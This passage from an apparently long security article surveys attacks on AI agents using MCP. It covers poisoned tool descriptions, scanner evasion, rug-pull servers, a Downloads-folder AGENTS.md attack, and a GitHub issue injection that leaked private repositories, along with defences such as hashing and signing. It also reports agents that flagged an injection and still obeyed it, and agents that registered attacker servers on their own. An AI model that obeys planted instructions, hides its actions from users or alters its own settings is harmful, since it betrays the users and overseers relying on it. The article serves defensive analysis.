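The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework:

| Model | Attack success rate |
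|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The newest Claude models did much better than the previous generation, so these results don't fit the idea that capable models are generally easier to attack. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs, citing the poisoned description. But newer models aren't always safer, since Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that how much work each company puts into safety training matters most.

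The attacks on Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 2 of 465 valid runs, but about 70 other runs ended in errors, which the researchers attribute to the provider's content filter. The filter presumably stopped the attack in those runs, but it also stopped the user's task, so an attacker might still be able to use a poisoned description to make an agent useless.

DeepSeek-R1's 3.6% is stranger, because attacks on the same model succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox. In the newer study, DeepSeek-R1's and Gemma 3's rates each stayed the same across the nine similar configurations. This may be because the two models rarely managed to call any tool in this set-up. That would protect them from tool poisoning, but it wouldn't show that they can recognise an attack.

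The models may also have learned to recognise these particular attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli took their scenarios from published techniques, which the companies could have used in training. The MCPTox results hint at how much familiar wording can matter. When Wang and colleagues added a conspicuous tag marking the malicious instruction as important, the average success rate rose slightly, but the rate for argument-changing attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 47.7% to 6.4%. An attacker who avoids well-known phrases might therefore do better against a model that scores well on a public test.

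More worryingly, in 4 of its 10 failures Claude Sonnet 5 told the user that the description contained a prompt injection and then sent the malicious call anyway. So a model can recognise an attack and still carry it out. A user who reads the warning may assume that the agent stopped, and a test that checks only the written answer would record a refusal, so studies have to check the tool calls themselves. Four runs are too few to estimate how common this behaviour is.

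### Scanning descriptions

The simplest defence is to scan tool descriptions before the model reads them. Invariant Labs released a scanner for this ten days after its disclosure (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner to test how effective such a check could be. It flagged descriptions that contained typical instruction phrases, encoded text or more than 500 characters.

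The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios. Its check for instruction phrases caught all 20, and its other two checks caught no others. The scenarios it missed included some with the attack in a tool's result, which a description scanner doesn't cover, and some with the instruction presented as company policy or written in another language. In one group of scenarios, demands written in Chinese or German and presented as compliance steps succeeded 66.0% of the time.

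The scanner also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%), mostly because they contained reasonable instructions for the model to use a related tool instead. At that rate, a user with thirty harmless tools would get about two false alarms, and people who see many false alarms learn to ignore alarms.

An attacker who knows about scanners can also rewrite a description until it passes. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with three language models. One writes candidate descriptions, a second checks whether they look malicious, and a third tests whether they make an agent call the wrong tool. The first model then uses the feedback to write better candidates.

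The researchers tried the resulting descriptions on 548 MCPTox cases in which the poisoned tool is never called. The highest success rate was 84.2%, for GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and the lowest of the 12 settings was 7.4%. They ran each setting only once, on one test set. The comparison with hand-written attacks is also doubtful for GPT-3.5-turbo. Li and colleagues report that the hand-written descriptions succeeded 48.2% of the time on that model, while the MCPTox paper gives between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same kind of attack. The figures are much closer for most other models in both papers.

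The effect on detection may matter more. With o1-mini as the judge, Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the hand-written descriptions but only about 1% of the optimised ones. A second detection method did better, but its rate fell from 77.4% to 31.4%. Li and colleagues report that stronger judges catch more, so these rates may improve as models do. For now, a clean scan is weak evidence that a description did not come from a determined attacker.

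### Checking names

Pydantic AI refuses to accept duplicate tool names, a simple rule that completely blocks some attacks. However, a malicious server can stop the whole agent from starting by copying a name. A host could instead add the server's name to each tool's name, so that both tools can coexist without being confused.

When two tools had the same name, the researchers' own code kept the malicious one in five of the other frameworks, because those frameworks would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the two. The results for the 14 duplicate-name scenarios therefore partly reflect the researchers' choice, not just how the frameworks handle duplicates.

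Rules about tool names would not have stopped Invariant Labs' email attack, because the malicious tool had its own name and the agent called the real email tool.

### Looking inside the model

Since a shadowing attack can produce a normal-looking call to a trusted tool, some researchers have tried to detect what caused the call. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindGuard*, a team that overlaps with MCPTox's, use the model's attention, which is a set of numbers for how strongly each token it produces draws on each earlier token. MindGuard adds up the attention between a tool call and each part of the context, after filtering out tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever the text is about. For every tool that the agent did not call, it then calculates a ratio:

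α = *a* / (*u* + *c*)

Here *a* is the influence of the uncalled tool's description on the call, *u* is that of the user's request, and *c* is that of the called tool's description. An uncalled tool should normally have little influence, so α is small. In the email attack, the adding tool's description supplies the recipient's address, which should make α large. If α is above a chosen threshold, MindGuard blocks the call and identifies the uncalled tool as the source.

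On MCPTox, with a threshold of 0.9 on Qwen3-8b, MindGuard caught 91.2% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on 0.9% of normal calls made with a poisoned description in the context. The paper also reports average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless calls. Its headline figure of 94–99% comes from tests where the harmless calls had no poisoned tools in their context. When a poisoned tool was present but had not affected the call, average precision ranged from 81.6% to 98.1%, depending on the model.

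MindGuard needs access to the model's internal calculations. Companies that run an open model on their own machines have this access, as do providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but the providers' customers don't. Wang and colleagues argue that attackers would find it hard to influence a call without attracting attention, but they did not test an attack designed to do so.

A more basic limitation is that MindGuard ignores calls to the poisoned tool itself. Its formula treats the called tool's description as a legitimate influence, and the researchers assume that other controls will stop such calls. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, nothing stopped these calls, and about half of the successful attacks used them.

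### How often real servers are poisoned

All these rates describe what happens once a user has connected to a malicious server. They don't show how likely users are to connect to one, and there is little evidence on this.

Lusk (2026), in *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It*, scanned the code of 1,139 servers from public lists, GitHub and the package registry npm. The scanner flagged seven for suspicious descriptions or parameters, and Lusk confirmed none of them as tool poisoning after checking by hand. Two were security tools that contained attack phrases because they searched for them, and another was a deliberate test case. (Lusk gives reasons for only five of the seven.)

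If the servers were a random sample and the scanner never missed an attack, finding no attacks in 1,139 servers would mean the true rate is probably below about 0.3%. If the scanner caught only 20 of 45 attacks, as Shaikh and Montaruli's did, the limit would be about 0.6%. Neither limit covers servers that behave differently once they are running, or servers that an attacker sends directly to a chosen victim.

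A study by Hasan and others reported far more tool poisoning, in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers (about 104), according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Lusk's scanner flagged only 0.6% of servers, even before the manual check. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the studies counted different things. For example, the higher figure might include suspicious patterns that nobody confirmed as attacks.

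Poisoned descriptions are therefore probably rare among public servers, and missing authentication is much more common, as Lusk also found. If they are that rare, nearly every scanner alert will be a false alarm. But a single poisoned server can still do serious harm if it becomes popular, and at least one attacker has shown interest in the method, by preparing false tool definitions for Amazon's decoy server in August 2026.

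### Whose job it is to stop it

Before publishing, Shaikh and Montaruli reported five problems to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. Only one report was specifically about tool poisoning. The others covered related weaknesses, including descriptions or parameters that change later and a failure to check a tool's inputs.

LangChain received two of the reports. It replied to one that its library is supposed to pass on information exactly as the server provides it and is the wrong place for validation. It replied to the other, about input checks, that the software was working as intended. Microsoft replied about AutoGen, a relative of AG2 that was not part of the experiment. It pointed out that the attacker must already control a server, and that AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. The company deepset, which makes Haystack, also considered this a matter of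 trusted configuration. It expects users to vet a server as they would any other outside service, but agreed to make the risk clearer in its documentation. The maintainers of MCP's official software replied that hosts should protect users by reviewing tool calls.

These arguments have some merit. A library that rewrites descriptions could break legitimate tools and, judging by the scanner test, might be poor at recognising malicious ones. A malicious server that runs unrestricted on the user's machine can also do harm without involving the model. But a user may trust a remote or confined server to add numbers without wanting it to have any influence over their email, and the frameworks give them no way to specify this.

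The maintainers' answer depends on hosts showing users what they are approving. Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP applications and found that five did not check tool descriptions. In Claude Desktop and Cline, the approval dialog contained every argument, but users had to scroll sideways to read a long one in full. A user could therefore click "Approve" without seeing that an argument contained a stolen password.

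## Servers that turn malicious after approval

In a rug pull, a server that was harmless when the user approved it later becomes malicious. Reading every tool description before approval doesn't prevent this, because the host requests the list of tools again when it reconnects, and the server can send a different one.

### The Deadbugz campaign

On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects within 74 minutes. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can merge into their code or close. In *Deadbugz*, a report for the company Pillar Security, Fogel (2026) identified these requests as a campaign to distribute a malicious MCP server.

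Seventeen of the pull requests added a remote server named `productivity-suite` to a project's MCP configuration. A developer who later opened the project in a coding assistant might connect to it. Four pointed to a hidden Python file on the developer's own machine. These would have done nothing unless the file already existed, and Fogel doesn't explain how it would have got there. The last two were submissions to directories or lists.

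The remote server worked like this:

1. A client connected and received two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it.
2. The server counted the calls from each client and returned normal results for the first three.
3. After the third call, it changed its replies to requests for tool descriptions and prompt templates. The tools kept their names.
4. The new text told the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and the user's command history, and to hide this from the user.

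The server had no access to the user's files, so the attack depended on the agent searching with its own tools. Fogel's team triggered the change with harmless requests and confirmed that the change matched the server's public source code. They did not report testing whether a model would obey the new instructions, which probably depends heavily on the model, as it does with other poisoned descriptions.

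The attack also depends on when the host requests the tool list again. The server declared that its list could change, which lets a compatible client refresh it during a session. With a host that requests the list only when it connects, the attack would have worked only if the host reconnected and the server recognised it, with the count still in memory.

Pillar named no victims. At the time of its review, the maintainers had merged none of the 23 pull requests through GitHub's usual mechanism, and 19 were closed. This suggests that the main delivery route failed, but someone could still have connected, because a maintainer can copy a proposed change by hand and a developer might open a pull request in a coding assistant to test it. The operator may know more about any victims than Pillar does if they turned on an option in the server's code to notify them when a client connected, made its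 first call and reached the threshold.

Victims might also struggle to find out what happened. *ChainWatch* (2026), a paper on detecting multi-step attacks, points out that the MCP specification doesn't require anyone to log tool calls. Fogel advises anyone whose machine connected to the server to save the client's logs before cleaning up.

### Why a review at installation misses the change

With a server like this one, the user, a typical scanner and the model receive different things:

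| When | Who checks or uses the server | What the server sends |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | The user | Two harmless tool descriptions |
| Security check | A scanner that requests the tool list | The same two descriptions |
| First three calls | The model | The same descriptions, then correct results |
| After the third call | The model | The same tool names, with instructions to find credentials and hide the search |

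The program never changed. Its public source code contained the malicious text from the start, so a reviewer could have found it by reading the code but would have missed it by only connecting to the server for a few minutes. A scanner could make four calls and then request the tool list again, but another attacker could wait until the hundredth call, or change the description only for certain users or during a short period.

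MCP doesn't reliably warn the host when a tool's description changes. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reproduced a rug pull on a server built with a reference software library. A tool's description changed between two requests in the same session, and no protocol message signalled the change.

A user's approval of a server can stay in effect for a long time. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences, hosts often relaunch every registered server when the system starts, without asking the user again.

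### Three other ways to betray an approval

Six days after naming tool poisoning, Invariant Labs described a rug pull, in which a server changes a tool's description after the user approves it, in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). An agent in Cursor was connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server whose only tool returned a random fact. The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. The second time the malicious server launched, it sent a new description with false rules for sending WhatsApp messages. The agent followed them and sent the user's chat history to the attacker's number.

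This attack also used tool shadowing, so confining the malicious program would not have helped. Cursor asked the user to approve the outgoing message, but the visible part of the dialog contained only the word "Hi" and an unfamiliar phone number.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs removed the malicious server and sent the user a WhatsApp message with planted instructions. The agent leaked the user's contacts, so preventing rug pulls would not have made it safe.

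The npm package postmark-mcp was an impostor's copy of the official server for Postmark, a service for sending email. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the package's developer, so the attack needed no prompt injection. The security company Koi, which discovered this, reports that nothing else changed.

The server added the extra recipient after the model made its call, so the call itself contained only the recipients the user wanted. A user who read the whole approval dialog would have seen nothing wrong, and a better-trained model would not have prevented the attack.

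Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work before it turned malicious. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's publication to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to two days later. If those dates are right, developers had only two days to adopt the tool before it turned malicious. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* also dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September.

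The number of stolen emails is unknown. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 a day, but calls this a guess. It started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that about 300 organisations were using the package, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total, some of which may have been automated or repeated. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not remove it from machines that already had it.

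A shared project can include an MCP configuration file. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that once a user approved a server listed in such a file, Cursor trusted any launch command that later appeared under the same name. An attacker could add a harmless command to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace it with a malicious one. Cursor would run the new command every time the colleague opened the project.

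The attacker needed permission to change the shared project or a way to write files on the victim's machine, according to CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136*. Tenable rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10 and reports no exploitation before disclosure. The Check Point researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Any change to the configuration, even an added space, now requires new approval.

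The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | What changed | What the attacker needed | Relies on deceiving the model? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadbugz | Tool descriptions and prompt templates | A user who connects to the server | Yes | No named victims |
| WhatsApp demonstration | Tool description | A user who also has a trusted WhatsApp server | Yes | None (an experiment) |
| postmark-mcp | Server code | A user who installs the impostor's package | No | Unknown number of copied emails |
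| Cursor flaw | Launch command | Write access to a shared project or the victim's files | No | No reported exploitation before disclosure |

### When the agent adds the server itself

In each of those cases, the attacker exploited something a user had approved. An attack reported in October 2026 had the agent register the attacker's server on its own.

The company Forever Security stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from a file in the Downloads folder named `AGENTS.md`, a name developers use for files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Nobody knew how the file had got there. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers suspect a website put it there, since a browser can save a file to Downloads without asking the user.

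The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then reproduced the attack in an isolated virtual machine. They opened OpenAI's Codex in the folder and gave it an ordinary task. Before starting, Codex added a server called "project tools" to its own settings and installed the package. As Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* explains, these settings apply to the whole machine, so every later session loads the attacker's server, whatever project the user opens.

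The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts, according to the researchers' statement in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. Codex follows such an instruction file only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. The file contained 13 KB of dull engineering guidelines, and its length apparently helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install the package.

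Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers wrote a different file for it, with instructions to send its model requests through an attacker's server described as an internal company gateway. Claude Code did so about 50% of the time. Each request carried the user's login token, which the researchers used to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code in the same session. The 90% and 50% rates are for different attacks, so they don't measure how much safer one product is than the other.

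These rates come from Forever itself. Clubic reports that Bleeping Computer confirmed one part of the attack, that a web page could save a harmless file this way. Half of Forever's customers sometimes run an agent in the Downloads folder, so the set-up is plausible.

Such a file can also come from a code library. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious library wrote one while Codex was preparing a project. OpenAI replied that this did not significantly increase the risk, since a compromised library is already dangerous. That is a reasonable answer for a library that can run code, but a website that can only save a text file normally lacks that ability.

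Forever does not consider this a bug that OpenAI or Anthropic can patch, because the agents are meant to follow the file. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) lists its advice, including not starting agents in Downloads and checking their settings for unfamiliar servers.

### Pinned versions

Pinning a package means running one exact version of it until someone deliberately changes it. This would have protected people who had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp, but not those who first installed version 1.0.16. The pin also has to cover the other packages the server uses. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of MCP threats, includes attacks that change one of those packages and leave the server's own code alone. Pinned software also misses security fixes until someone updates it.

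Users cannot pin the code of a remote server, because its operator decides what runs. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no way to pin the descriptions either, so an audit of a server one day may not describe its behaviour the next. Pinning the code would not have stopped Deadbugz even if users had run the server on their own machines, because the same version produced both the harmless and the malicious text.

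### Hashes and renewed approval

A hash is a short value that a program calculates from text. If the text changes, the hash almost certainly does too. A host could store the hash of each tool's definition when the user approves it, compare it with the hash of every later definition, and block the tool if they differ. Fogel recommends this kind of check, followed by a new request for approval. The check would have caught the changed descriptions in Deadbugz and the WhatsApp demonstration.

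The check has to cover everything the server can place in the context. In the interaction Fogel published, the malicious instructions arrived in a prompt template, so a hash of the tool list alone would have missed them. Prompt templates are also harder to check, since their text can legitimately vary with the arguments the client sends. The host would also have had to check the launch command to catch the Cursor attack.

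A hash shows that something has changed, but the user still has to decide whether the change is malicious. The paper on Unicode concealment describes instructions written in characters that don't appear on the approval screen but still reach the model. The host would detect the change, but the user would see two descriptions that looked the same. An attacker could also make many small changes, each harmless-looking enough to approve. If legitimate servers change their descriptions often, users may stop reading approval requests.

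The host also has to keep its record of approvals where the agent can't edit it. In Forever's tests, Codex changed its own settings. If an agent can change both the list of servers and the stored hashes, planted instructions could make it approve the attacker's server.

### Signed definitions

In *ETDI*, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose that each provider sign its tool definitions with a private key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key, which it gets from a source it trusts. A valid signature shows who issued the definition and that nobody has altered it since. Any change requires a new version number and a new signature.

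The client in their proposal responds to each situation differently:

- It rejects a definition with an invalid signature.
- If the content has changed but the version number hasn't, it records possible tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again.
- It also asks for approval of a new version.
- If the server offers an older version than the approved one, the client records a warning and applies whatever policy the user or company has chosen.

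The policy for older versions matters because their signatures are still valid. A server could return to a version with a known weakness, which *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) treats as a separate attack. A client that allowed this would be exposed to a flaw the provider had already fixed.

A signature's main advantage over a plain hash is that it identifies the provider. The impostor behind postmark-mcp could not have signed as Postmark, so a client that expected Postmark's key would have rejected the package. But a dishonest provider can sign malicious definitions with its own key. The operator of Deadbugz could have signed both sets of descriptions, and the user would still have had to judge the second set.

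Bhatt and colleagues also want to detect changes to the software behind a definition. A provider can include a hash of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the responses it returns. The hash would reveal a new input, for example, but not a change in how the code handles existing inputs. The extra line in postmark-mcp would probably have passed this check. The paper's example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool that begins to search the user's documents, could also pass if its requests and responses stayed the same.

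### Controlled registries

A company can restrict its employees to servers from a registry it controls. If the hosts enforce this restriction, a stranger's pull request can't connect them to an unknown server like `productivity-suite`. An open directory offers much less protection, because anyone can try to get a server listed, as the sender of the Deadbugz pull requests apparently did.

The registry's reviewers still face the same problem as a scanner that runs at installation. They can store a copy of a local server's code and distribute only that copy, which prevents silent updates. For a remote server, they can store only its address and a record of how it behaved when they tested it.

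A registry can also withdraw a server once somebody discovers an attack, but hosts have to check the registry at every launch, not just at installation. The public malicious-package record for postmark-mcp, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), is dated 26 September, nine days after the malicious version appeared. A check at installation would not have warned anyone who installed the server before that date.

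### When the definitions never change

A remote server can turn malicious without changing its definitions, signature or registry entry. Suppose the random-fact tool returns real facts for a month and then one that contains instructions for the agent. A hash can't detect this, because the results are supposed to change. The operator can also replace the code behind the tool, and the user can't inspect the new code.

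Hosts can limit the damage by restricting which data may pass from one server to another. The restriction has to be quite specific to stop a server like postmark-mcp, which needed both the text of the emails and permission to send them. Blocking unknown network addresses might not have helped, since the stolen copies went out as ordinary email. Koi advises users to search their email logs for blind copies to the attacker's domain. This can work because the logs include recipients that the server added after the user approved the call.

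## How a public GitHub issue led an agent to private repositories

An agent can leak private data even when none of the servers it uses is malicious. In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server. The attacker had only an ordinary GitHub account, and did not control any server or have access to the user's machine.

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which contain a project's files and their history. The owner decides whether a repository is public or private. On a public repository, anyone with an account can normally open an issue, which is a bug report or suggestion for the people who run the project.

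### The attack, call by call

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user with a public repository, a simple Pac-Man game, and several private ones. The user had connected Claude Desktop to the GitHub server, and the model was Claude 4 Opus, which was very new at the time. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker opened an issue on the Pac-Man repository. The software developer Simon Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, quotes the beginning, which praised the project and regretted that its author was not better known. To fix this, it suggested reading a file in each of the author's repositories and writing a new chapter.
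2. The user asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository.
3. The agent fetched the issues and read the attacker's.
4. The agent read files in the private repositories.
5. The agent opened a pull request on the public repository that contained what it had found.

Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

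The agent stayed within the user's permissions. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the server works through the user's own account, so it can reach whatever the user can.

| Step | Whose authority | Why it looked legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the issue | The attacker's | Strangers report bugs on public projects every day |
| Fetching the issues | The user's | The user had just asked for this |
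| Reading private repositories | The user's | Owners read their own files, and coding agents often need several projects |
| Opening the pull request | The user's | Owners propose changes to their own projects |
| Reading the pull request | Nobody's in particular | The repository is public |

GitHub checks whether the user has permission to make each call, and here the user had permission for all of them. The harm came from how the calls were connected. The stranger's text led the agent to read private repositories, and the agent then put what it read in a public pull request. GitHub's permission checks don't cover either connection. Invariant Labs therefore says that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem with a patch.

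### Approval, and attacks that don't need it

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the attack required a user who had chosen "Always Allow" or who approved the requests without reading them carefully. A careful user had a good chance of stopping the attack at the last step, because the text of the pull request included their own salary. The earlier request to read a private file would have been much harder to judge.

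*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) cites Anthropic usage figures in which about 20% of new users approve everything automatically, compared with over 40% of experienced users. Anthropic has since made Claude Code's auto mode, which asks for fewer approvals, the default on several plans (Willison, 2026).

Invariant Labs published one successful conversation and no success rate, so its demonstration shows that the attack could work on a leading model, but not how often. Similar attacks on GitHub agents kept working in 2026. *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one that has since been patched.

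Some of the newer targets are agents that start work without a user. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* covers attacks on three agents, from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Opening a pull request can be enough to start such an agent, although GitHub's Copilot acted only after a user assigned the attacker's issue to it. The attacker wrote instructions in a title or comment, and the agent published its own credentials on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them. In Anthropic's case, the software copied the pull request's title into the system prompt, so a stranger's text appeared where the developer's instructions normally go.

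*GitLost*, written by Sasi Levi for the security company Noma, reports the closest repetition of the 2025 attack. An issue on an organisation's public repository caused GitHub's own Agentic Workflows to retrieve data from the organisation's private repositories. This later GitHub product had much the same weakness that Invariant Labs had demonstrated about a year earlier.

### Willison's three conditions

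Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for this kind of risk. An attacker may be able to steal data through an agent that has:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which means any text or image that an attacker can get into the model's context
- a way to send data out.

The GitHub server meets all three conditions by itself. It can read private repositories, read issues written by strangers, and open public pull requests. One server was also enough in the WhatsApp demonstration once the attacker sent the user a message.

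An agent might have two tools, one that reads a company's payroll database and one that draws charts on the user's screen. The payroll data is very sensitive, but if only payroll staff can write to the database, a stranger can't get instructions into the agent's context, and the agent has no way to send the data out. If the user then adds a tool that fetches web pages, the agent meets all three conditions, because a web page can contain instructions and the address the agent requests can contain stolen data. Willison points out that loading an image or giving the user a link to click can also send data out.

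The test takes some care to apply. In the payroll example, the database's content is no longer fully trusted if employees can fill in a free-text field, even though nobody has added a tool.

The three conditions cover only theft. An agent that reads strangers' messages and can delete files is dangerous even if it can't send anything. Publishing tools are also risky on their own. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and that the images included billing records.

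Willison observes that companies usually fix such attacks in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. With MCP, users combine tools from different companies, so no single company can block every route. For example, the GitHub server's developers can't know whether a user has also connected an email server that could send the data out.

### How many tools can play each part

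In a paper previously titled *Mind Your Server*, Zhao and colleagues measured how common the necessary tools are. They call this kind of attack a parasitic toolchain, because the attacker's instructions take over a chain of legitimate tools during a task the user wanted. They collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 public servers and looked for tools that fill three roles, which closely match Willison's conditions.

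First, a language model read each tool's description and suggested roles for it, and three people checked the suggestions. This left 5,666 candidates. The researchers then had a real MCP host, such as Cursor, call the candidates to see whether they could do what their descriptions claimed. They confirmed 1,062 tools (8.7%), spread over 370 servers (27.2%):

| Role | Confirmed tools |
|---|---|
| Bring in text from outside sources | 487 |
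| Read private data | 406 |
| Send data out | 190 |

The role counts add up to more than 1,062 because 19 tools had more than one role. Two tools could fill all three, including one that runs any command it receives.

These counts are probably too low. About 30% of the servers required accounts that the researchers could not easily get, and others needed complicated software or didn't run properly. A tool that failed for one of these reasons could still work for a real user. However, a confirmed role only means that a tool can do something when the user asks for it by name, not that a model would use it for an attacker.

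Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools each and tested each chain ten times in Cursor, with automatic approval on. The user asked for something ordinary, such as the contents of a web page, and the page contained the attacker's instructions. A trial succeeded only if private data reached the attacker's chosen destination.

Nine of the paper's ten chains worked at least once, and the attack succeeded in 36 of 100 trials. The best chain, which fetched a page, read a file and sent an email, worked eight times. The one that never worked combined a web page, a work plan and a tool for naming a music collection. Zhao and colleagues think it failed because such unrelated tools don't naturally go together. If so, an attack is more likely to succeed when there is a plausible reason to send the stolen data to its destination, as in the GitHub issue, where a chapter about the author belonged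 in the author's own project.

They also ran the web-file-email chain on several models in up to five applications, with three versions of the instructions. Adding up their results for each model gives:

| Model | Successful trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 of 60 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 | 71% |
| Cursor's automatic choice | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 | 16% |
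| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 75 | 0% |

The choice of model mattered most, as it did in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned descriptions, but the application sometimes mattered too. Nine of the 12 successful attacks on GPT-4.1 came in OpenAI's Codex, which accounted for only 15 of the model's 75 trials.

The two zeros are encouraging but limited evidence. If the trials were independent, 75 failures would be consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 4%, and an attacker who can keep posting issues gets many attempts. The researchers also tested only three versions of the instructions, did not adapt them to the models that resisted, and included no model from 2026. In Shaikh and Montaruli's experiment, the newest Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks, which suggests that they would do well here too. But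 the leaks from GitHub's agents in 2026 show that products built on recent models can still fail.

### Sequences of harmless calls

Each call in the GitHub attack looked acceptable by itself. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), short for Sequential Tool Attack Chaining, studies this problem more generally. In one of its examples, an attacker asks the agent to compress an important document into an archive, then to delete the original as a duplicate, and then to clear out old archives. The third request destroys the only remaining copy.

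STAC tests whether an agent notices that a series of reasonable requests leads to harm. The attacker is whoever is typing to the agent, such as someone who has taken over an account, so STAC doesn't measure indirect prompt injection. Li and colleagues leave that for future work.

The researchers generated the attacks automatically:

1. A model planned a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last was harmful.
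2. Another model ran the calls in a simulated environment and repaired any that failed.
3. A third wrote innocent-looking user messages that would lead to every call except the last. Together with the calls and their results, these became a made-up conversation history.
4. A fourth model continued the conversation with the agent under test and had up to three turns to get it to make the final call.

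The attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across 483 cases and eight models. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged the results. Li and colleagues say that human checks are still needed.

The tested agents did not make the earlier calls but received a history in which they appeared to have made them, so the 91.2% measures how often an agent took the last step. The test is fair if the attacker can forge a history, which some agent software allows, but it skips several points where an agent making those calls might have refused or made a mistake.

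The chain accounts for a minority of the successes. In the paper's comparison on 390 of the cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time, while a single message asking for the final step, with no history, succeeded 72.8% of the time. Many of these final steps, like deleting old archives, seem harmless unless the agent knows what happened before.

When the researchers moved to real MCP servers for files and web browsing, the rate for GPT-4.1 fell to 35.5% on 32 tasks. It was 12.5% without prepared chains, so the chains still helped, but the difference is only about seven tasks. The attacker in this test knew what the tools were but had to use them to discover the files and data. That is closer to an outsider's position, so 35.5% is a better guide to outside attacks than the earlier, higher rate. None of the eight models is newer than mid-2025.

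Instructing GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits over the full conversation before each tool call lowered its failure rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%. After two more attempts, the rate rose to 86.7%.

### Do ten servers mean a 92% risk?

In a much-quoted estimate, the security company Pynt (2025) puts the "exploitation risk" at 9% with one MCP server and 36% with two. Pynt's summary of the research gives 92% for ten, which VentureBeat reported as the probability of exploitation.

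The estimate comes from 281 popular MCP set-ups. In *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs*, Yosef checked whether each one took input from untrusted sources and whether it had a sensitive capability, anything from basic file operations to control of cloud services. Pynt found untrusted input in 13% and a sensitive capability in 72%, and classed the 9% that had both as high-risk.

If each of ten servers independently had a 9% chance of being high-risk, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or about 61%. But this calculation omits the risk of combining servers. A server that only reads email and a server that only runs commands are each acceptable under Pynt's definition, yet an agent connected to both can read a stranger's email and run a command in response. The risk therefore depends on whether the whole set includes both a server that reads untrusted content and one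 that runs commands.

Suppose a user picks *n* servers at random. By Pynt's figures, 87% of servers take no untrusted input, 28% have no sensitive capability, and 24% have neither property. The chance that the set has both is then:

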